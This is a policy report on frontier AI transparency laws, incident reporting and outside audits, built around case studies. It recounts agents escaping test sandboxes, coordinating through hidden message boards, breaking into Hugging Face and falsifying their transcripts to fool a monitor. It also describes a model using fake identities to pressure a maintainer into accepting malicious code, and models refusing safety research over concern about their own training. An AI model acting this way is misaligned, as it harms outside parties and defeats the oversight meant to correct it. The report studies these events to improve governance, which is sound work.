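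These figures need some caution. An AI model from Anthropic's Claude family did most of the coding, on documents that include Anthropic's own, and no second person coded them independently. Under the coding rules, a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened, which inflates the three-quarters figure. Zhu's review of 244 entries mostly made companies look better, by reclassifying "silent" changes as "partially announced". The contrast between weakenings and strengthenings held in seven of eight pairs, so the pattern is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

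Developers varied widely in how they reported changes to their frameworks. Anthropic has published fully marked-up comparisons for every revision of its main framework since version 2.2, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but it does not require any agency to publish a review of compliance with its reporting duties. California's first annual reports, due in January 2027, will cover incidents and whistleblowers. Information about the first year is piecemeal. Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework came with an itemised list of changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers could not check the list against them. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still counted how much detail frameworks need among the choices California had to make.

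California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to summarise the results of their assessments, but it includes no routine way to find out whether the summaries are accurate. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions", which is too harsh because developers must also disclose results.

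### Objections to mandatory reporting

Critics can argue that a company will disclose whatever makes it look good. A fixed list of topics helps, but only if the law specifies how much detail each one needs. For example, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI responded to California's AB 2013, a separate law on training data, with a short document listing sources such as "publicly available data", and Google with one brief statement covering services from Ads to YouTube. SB 53 has a similar weakness. A developer must summarise the assessments it carries out under its own framework, so a company whose framework requires few tests has little to report.

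The objection about trade secrets and security is stronger against publication than against reporting to officials. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* quotes a fear that disclosures would give rivals a "roadmap" to how companies like xAI train their models. A full description of a monitoring system might also help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade it. Redaction addresses both concerns, but the state laws let the developer decide what to redact and do not assign anyone to review each decision. Confidential access can also improve security. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

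In the United States, the First Amendment may limit what the government can require companies to disclose, because it restricts the state's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a seller to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, a test from the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, declined to apply this test to two state laws. One made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech (*X Corp. v. Bonta*). The other made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content (*NetChoice v. Bonta*). In both cases the court objected that the state was making companies express opinions on contested subjects. xAI has sued over AB 2013 partly on similar grounds.

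SB 53 looks safest from legal challenge where it requires test results. A score on a biology test is a fact about a product, like a car's crash-test rating. A judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion, and *NetChoice* suggests that courts may treat it as one. California could reply that each company reports under thresholds it chose itself, and that preventing mass-casualty attacks is a stronger public interest than learning how a website defines hate speech. It could also argue that the summaries on internal use are confidential, but this argument is weak because the children's assessments were also for officials and the court blocked them anyway. Courts would most likely uphold most of the reporting duties and scrutinize most closely any that require a company to give its view of a risk. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by requiring specific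 measurements, which would also make the reports more useful.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least to the current laws. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less owe only two kinds of report, the basic one and notices of critical safety incidents, and companies that build products on someone else's model owe none, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. The Index also gives some evidence that disclosure is affordable, since Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google and both scored much higher. Reporting the same information to several states in slightly different formats could still waste time, which is an argument for a common form.

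### Measures, readers and penalties

Reports are hard to compare when each developer chooses its own tests and how to describe them. STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), is one attempt to fix this. It specifies how model reports should describe chemical and biological evaluations. Rules could require such a standard without prescribing particular tests, which go out of date quickly. When a developer revises its framework, Zhu recommends listing every change to a commitment. State laws require developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but a developer can justify a revision in general terms without identifying each commitment it dropped.

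Someone also has to read the reports. SB 53 directs California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but does not require it to review the summaries on internal use. Developers need not send the office their frameworks, so noticing a weak one may depend on journalists and researchers. New York's design is better in this respect, because large developers pay the running costs of the new office, which can require them to submit their frameworks. Illinois also charges fees. Reviewers need expertise as well, which funding does not guarantee. California's emergency office has begun to acquire some, as someone who helped write the Carnegie report on SB 53 now works there.

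All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must follow this rule but face no fine under the Act for breaking it.

Large developers can also be fined for failing to follow their own frameworks. This makes their published commitments more credible, but it also gives them a reason to remove the precise ones. The weakening Zhu observed is consistent with this, although some of those revisions came before the laws took effect and must have had other causes. Minimum requirements for what a framework promises would reduce this incentive, because a company could no longer lower its legal risk just by promising less.

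## Reporting and investigating incidents

System cards and safety frameworks describe how a developer expects a model to behave. Incident reporting covers cases where the model behaves differently, or where someone steals or misuses it. After someone detects an event, the developer decides whether it meets the legal definition of an incident. If it does, the developer notifies an authority, investigators work out what happened and why, and the findings go to people who could prevent a repeat. Developers largely control detection and classification, because they hold the logs and apply the definition to their own conduct. An authority may therefore hear nothing about an event that the developer overlooked or judged too minor.

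### Definitions and deadlines

The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Most of the definition requires actual harm. It covers tampering with a frontier model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model, if this leads to death or injury. It also covers harm on the scale that the laws define as catastrophic risk.

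Only the clause on deception applies before anyone suffers harm. Under the California Legislature's text, developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". None of the three laws would require a report if a spy copied a frontier model's weights but hurt nobody.

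The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. The Code of Practice adds a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
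| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | 72 hours | Determination that an incident occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois), from 2027 | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
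| EU Code | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California, New York and Illinois all shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a company that is still studying its logs can argue that it has not yet discovered one. That argument is harder to make under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), where the deadline runs from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Levi and colleagues describe a similar rule in Illinois.

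California and New York require only four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The EU Code requires the chain of events and a root cause analysis. It also requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Aviation's two systems

American aviation has separate systems for accidents and for mistakes that could have caused one but didn't. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody gets hurt. The board is independent of the aviation regulator and can compel evidence. Airlines and manufacturers contribute expertise to its investigations, but the board writes the findings.

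The other system is confidential and voluntary. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report errors and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The regulator generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days, although accidents and crimes do not qualify. The system was set up after a 1974 crash near Washington, in which a TWA crew descended too early and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

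State AI laws resemble the accident system, but they set a much higher threshold for what counts as an incident and have no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate them. They also have no counterpart to the confidential system, although members of the public can report incidents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The company ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments without direct internet access, and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task demands. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They left one another messages in a shared software store, exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet, and found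 login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's own systems.

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the first agent messages to May, when an internal team also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using a message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and told its vendor about the flaw, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the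 message board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents built a new board the next day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. An alert on 19 July about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to credentials stolen from Hugging Face, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

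When a report is due depends heavily on which event starts the clock. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, a 72-hour rule would have required a notice by 30 June, well before the attack. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If the clock had started on 20 July, both deadlines would have fallen after OpenAI had made the incident public.

### What the outside investigators could see

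OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and interviewed nine researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

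About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the main message board joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. They were surprisingly well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents to run experiments that were meant to help the group but would probably ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, all of them small tests. The agents wanted to fool an automated check that they believed would read their transcripts, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

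The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said the models broke in to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, since many already believed their tasks had no solution. This matters for designing a remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop models from breaking in to learn about the scoring.

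METR's access was generous for a voluntary arrangement but narrow compared with the NTSB's. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later compromise of its own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how well OpenAI responded and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it made some judgement calls partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

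The investigation also had a technical weakness, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse transcripts that were too long for people to read in the time available. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. The basic facts are still fairly secure because message records and manual checks also support them, but the detailed account of what the agents intended deserves less confidence. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation that also traced the behaviour to particular training runs could take weeks or months.

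### Whether the law required a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local (2026). New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, but they would not have required a report either if those states' officials had read the shared definition the same way.

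Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception clause could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the event met all of the clause's conditions, noting that it was unclear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's evidence of falsified records, published 16 days after the hearing, makes deception easier to establish. A lawyer would still have to argue that an automated scorer counts as the developer's "monitoring". The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, but not an escape or false records.

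The hardest condition is that the event must demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider an incident with limited financial damage too remote from mass harm. The opposing argument is that SB 53 itself lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a route to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out against a real company. That argument is reasonable, but a company's lawyers could reject it in good faith, which is a serious flaw in a duty to send such a brief notice.

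The EU Code's category for cyberattacks fits the event much better, but it may not apply. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers internal models. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to disclose it. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state's Attorney General announced an investigation into the attack, according to Mission Local. California sued the company in November 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

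### Anthropic's website incidents

Smaller incidents are even less likely to qualify. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

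In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". No state law on frontier AI would have required Anthropic to report the tip to the state or the police. The incident-reporting rules direct notices to public authorities and do not require developers to tell the people or organisations a model has affected, who are often best placed to limit the damage. A short duty to notify them would cost little and would apply whether or not the event threatened a catastrophe.

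### When a company does not report

Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has missed or concealed an incident. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing.

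If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This protection is strong but covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois's law also protects whistleblowers, starting in January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York's final RAISE Act omits such protection, which leaves employees there with the state's general law.

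A dispute at OpenAI shows where these protections may not apply. In October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

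Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can have a sincere safety concern and still break a confidentiality rule. But even if Korbak's account is entirely right, SB 53 might not help, because an outside evaluator is not among the recipients it lists. Legislators could protect good-faith communication with evaluators the company has already engaged, within the scope of their work. Adding every outside group to the list would make it hard for companies to protect real secrets.

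### Wider definitions and their costs

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether officials can learn something about risk from an event. They suggest including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, and would require reports of stolen weights or loss of control even if no harm resulted. This standard would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack, and probably the compromise that OpenAI's staff found on 5 July. The burden on developers would be modest if they first sent a brief notice and followed it with details once they had contained the problem.

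Near misses are harder to define. Models try to cheat on difficult tests so often that reporting every attempt would make the important ones hard to find. A workable rule might be for developers to report promptly when an agent crosses a security boundary, for example by gaining internet access or administrator rights that nobody gave it. They could give only counts of lesser events in their periodic summaries.

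A wider definition of an incident helps only if companies look for incidents. The reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident or reasonably believes one has occurred, so a developer with poor monitoring has fewer to report, while one that searches its records carefully gets the bad publicity. Aviation reduces this problem by not punishing people who report their own mistakes, but the analogy with AI companies is imperfect because a pilot shares the danger with the passengers and gains nothing from a near miss, whereas a company may profit from the risky experiment that caused one. It seems safer to protect the individual engineer who reports an error than to excuse the company. It also seems safer to set minimum standards for monitoring, so that a company cannot avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

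The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests because confidentiality encourages candour and the reports can contain details that would help attackers. California's emergency office or Attorney General may pass them to other parts of government, but the office's yearly reports may contain only anonymised, aggregated information about them. The law covers perhaps five to eight large developers, so readers could often guess which company had a distinctive incident, and officials may have to leave out the most instructive details. NASA has less of this problem because it receives so many reports about similar aircraft and airports. For AI, officials could share technical warnings quickly with other developers and publish a fuller account after developers have fixed the weaknesses.

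Someone in government also has to recognise which reports matter. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information as one of California's early design choices. A short notice about agents leaving messages in a software store might have looked trivial to an official in June, as it did to OpenAI's own on-call staff. The office would need people who could ask the right follow-up questions, and SB 53's incident-reporting provisions do not expressly empower it to demand answers. Legislators also cannot tell whether a lack of reports means that systems are safe. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

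## How an audit of an AI developer works

An outside audit is one way to check whether a developer is complying with the law and keeping its own promises. People use the word "audit" to mean three things. Some audits only test a model, for example by asking it to break into a computer network. Others, called compliance reviews, check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The most ambitious audits assess the whole organisation, including its unreleased models, security and decision-making.

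*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025), a study led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), separates a company's compliance with its safety framework from adequacy, which is whether the framework and the measures behind it are good enough to control the risk. A company can do well on one and badly on the other; for example, a company that promises little can easily comply with its framework even if the framework is inadequate.

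*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors published in January 2026, argues for assessing the organisation. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a study of a public chatbot would not qualify. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI, which California's and New York's laws leave out.

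The main reason to audit the whole company is to avoid what the paper calls abstraction errors, which come from judging a company by one of its parts. A developer usually has many versions of a model, and an auditor may see only the best-behaved one. The company may later give that model a new tool or loosen a filter, so the audited version no longer matches the one in use. Security can also be strong in one place and weak in another. Filters on a public service don't help once someone has stolen the weights, and thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

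Developers tend to describe a more modest role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI companies, lists three purposes. Outsiders can confirm the company's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or checking that its conclusions follow from the evidence. They can test how robust those conclusions are with their own methods, including deliberate attacks on safeguards. They can also supplement the company's staff, as when a biologist designs a test that the company lacks the expertise to write. This third role may improve the testing, but it isn't an audit, because nobody is checking the company's claims. Readers of a system card that thanks outside experts therefore need to know which role the experts played.

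### From scope to follow-up

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company's framework commits it to keeping a model's safety case accurate after release. The auditor and the company first agree on which risks, systems and period the audit will cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting auditors widen this scope if they find something unexpected, because a company can pass a narrow audit while leaving serious risks unexamined.

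The auditor then needs a standard precise enough to check. Nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI, so auditors have to combine laws, industry practice and the company's own commitments. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to make a commitment measurable:

- The reviewer grades it directly, for example as met, partly met or not met. This is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation.
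- The company breaks it down into controls, which are specific practices that either exist or don't. For the safety case, these might include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer checks a random sample.
- The reviewer rates the underlying process on a five-level scale of maturity. The usual target is the third level, at which staff consistently carry out a fully defined process.

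Controls are the easiest of these to check. But a company could hold every scheduled meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case, so someone also has to read it and test its claims.

Next, the company gives the auditor access to models, records and staff to gather evidence. Ideally, the auditor sets the questions, measurements and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. The auditor must also confirm that the model being tested is the one customers use. The company should not see or keep the test questions, and auditors can include distinctive marker data in them to detect later whether a model has trained on them. Sometimes there is little evidence to gather. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming.

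Auditors should state how confident they are in each finding. In this example, the auditor might find that staff held all the meetings but did not update the safety case when the model gained internet access. The company then has a right of reply, which lets it correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and answer preliminary conclusions, perhaps by showing that another team had made the update in a separate document. *Frontier AI Auditing* would put these replies on the record, where readers can see what the company disputed, and send unresolved disagreements to arbitration.

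The full report goes to the company's executives and board, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Both versions should describe the scope, what the auditor left out and why, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the level of confidence in them. But a company may publish much less. Technology firms, for example, commonly advertise a security certificate but show the report behind it only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement.

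Follow-up matters most when an audit finds a problem. The company can carry on as planned, or it can delay a release until it has fixed the most important failures. Even a favourable finding should lapse when the facts behind it change. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests reviewing things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, adding reviews after events such as a release or a serious incident, and using automated monitoring for settings that change from day to day.

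### What different kinds of access allow

An auditor who can only query a model can show that it has a dangerous ability or that a filter fails. The auditor learns more if the company also provides the model's intermediate reasoning and a version without safeguards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators still had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025. They could not tell whether the company was using a more capable model internally or had reported its own tests selectively.

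Access to a model's internals means access to its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. One common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as one that accompanies deception. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. It also cites a game in which teams searched for a hidden objective in a model, and those with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the model's internals.

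The probe results are impressive, but an auditor could not assume that every alarm was correct. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, a million responses would include 1,000 deceptive ones, and the probe would catch at least 950 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. Probes are therefore more useful for choosing which transcripts to read than for proving that a model lied. They may also work less well on kinds of deception missing from their training examples.

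Auditors need documents and staff to learn how a company makes decisions, because querying its models or inspecting their internals doesn't reveal this. Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's sources into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails, show whether it has put those intentions into practice. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs of a process with the people who carry it out, show whether the practice works day to day. Technical sources include test results, system logs and the models themselves. For example, a policy might require a safety team's approval before release, and an email might show that the team gave it, but an interview might reveal that the team had two hours to decide.

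People may hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic addressed the last of these worries in its agreement with METR, which followed incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests. The agreement permits Anthropic employees to share confidential information and lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The investigation runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

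Giving auditors access also creates risks for the company. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that arose through third parties. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to expose Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce the risk by tracking which files auditors open, dividing sensitive material among them, or having them work on site. Secure computing environments that hide the model from the auditor and the test from the company would also help. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, have tried one, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

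### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ greatly in depth, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Each level indicates how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion. That conclusion may be unfavourable, so a high level doesn't mean that a company is safe.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
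| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals; logs, safety cases and decision records; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; practice that departs from policy | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
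| 3: high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

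At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could confirm that the company's internal test results are reproducible and that the company followed its own release procedure. At level 3, the auditor could also confirm that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Level 4 is meant to support similar conclusions even if the company is trying hard to cheat, which is why the paper connects it with arms control.

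The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI because it is the best achieved in current practice. One of the first examples was METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. The paper sets level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might be defined, for example, as those that produced a system in the past year that was less than three months behind the best. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements, and looks beyond a single system. Levels 3 and 4 depend on methods that don't yet work well enough, such as accounting for all of a company's computing power. The paper estimates that they might be ready in early and late 2027 if investment began soon.

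The recommendation seems sensible, though level 1 audits could mislead the public. Their conclusions apply to one system for a short time, but people may hear only that the company passed an audit. Level 2 would be a large improvement, and cost is a poor reason for a big developer to refuse it, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which California's fuller duties begin. A level 2 audit could still miss an internal model that the company did not mention. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack does not fit neatly on this scale, because it lasted only six days but included staff interviews and the agents' reasoning. Readers of an audit report would do well to check what the auditors had access to and what the audit excluded, as well as its level.

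### Designs for a compliance review

A review of compliance with a safety framework is narrower than a full audit and easier to start. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both committed to commissioning one by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues offer three designs:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
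| Sources | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the commitments directly | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| Disclosure | State publicly that a review took place | Publish the overall result; give key outsiders a summary | Publish the summary; give key outsiders detailed results |
| If the company falls short | No delay | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
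| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Accounting firms know how to review compliance and protect secrets, while evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI. Pairing them makes sense because each has little experience in the other's area.

Under the minimalist design, the reviewer would see mostly charts, minutes and public statements, which cannot show whether staff follow the framework, and the public would learn only that a review had happened. The design's main value may be inside the company. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers.

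Vague commitments are a problem for all three designs. Anthropic's framework, for example, said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a commitment it could not have broken whatever it did. Homewood and colleagues recommend commitments with a trigger, so that a particular test result would require the company to consult an expert. They also suggest that reviewers list the commitments that were too vague to check. Publishing this list would help outsiders judge whether a framework is adequate, even though the reviewer's task was only to check compliance.

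### What outside testers have found

AISI tested more than 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025, according to Seth and Sankarapu. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But the public can seldom match a finding to a fix, because system cards often leave out the outside testers' methods and sometimes their names. This makes it hard to know how often a developer hears about a problem and releases the model anyway.

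Most of these tests measure what a model can do. Testing whether it would misbehave if given the chance is harder, as AISI acknowledged when it tested Anthropic's Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. AISI simulated work inside an AI company to look for signs that the models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed cases. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with such research, giving reasons such as concern about taking part in their own training. Open refusal is much less worrying than secret sabotage, but a company that relied on these models for safety work would still need to know about it.

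Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model pursues a goal of its own while hiding it from the people in charge. Its testers create situations in which the model's instructions conflict with another goal, and usually work with queries and supporting documents. Seth and Sankarapu report that Apollo's 2025 work with OpenAI showed that better access helps testers draw out this behaviour.

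In at least one case, a company found a problem while preparing for an outside investigation. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR's investigation in August found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, seven months old, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

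### The UK institute's July 2026 test

All four of those incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the access was deliberate. AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It let the agents download tools from the internet, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking in order to measure the models' full ability.

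In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (about 21%), and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

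In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

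The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task. The prompt cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because AISI had assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction.

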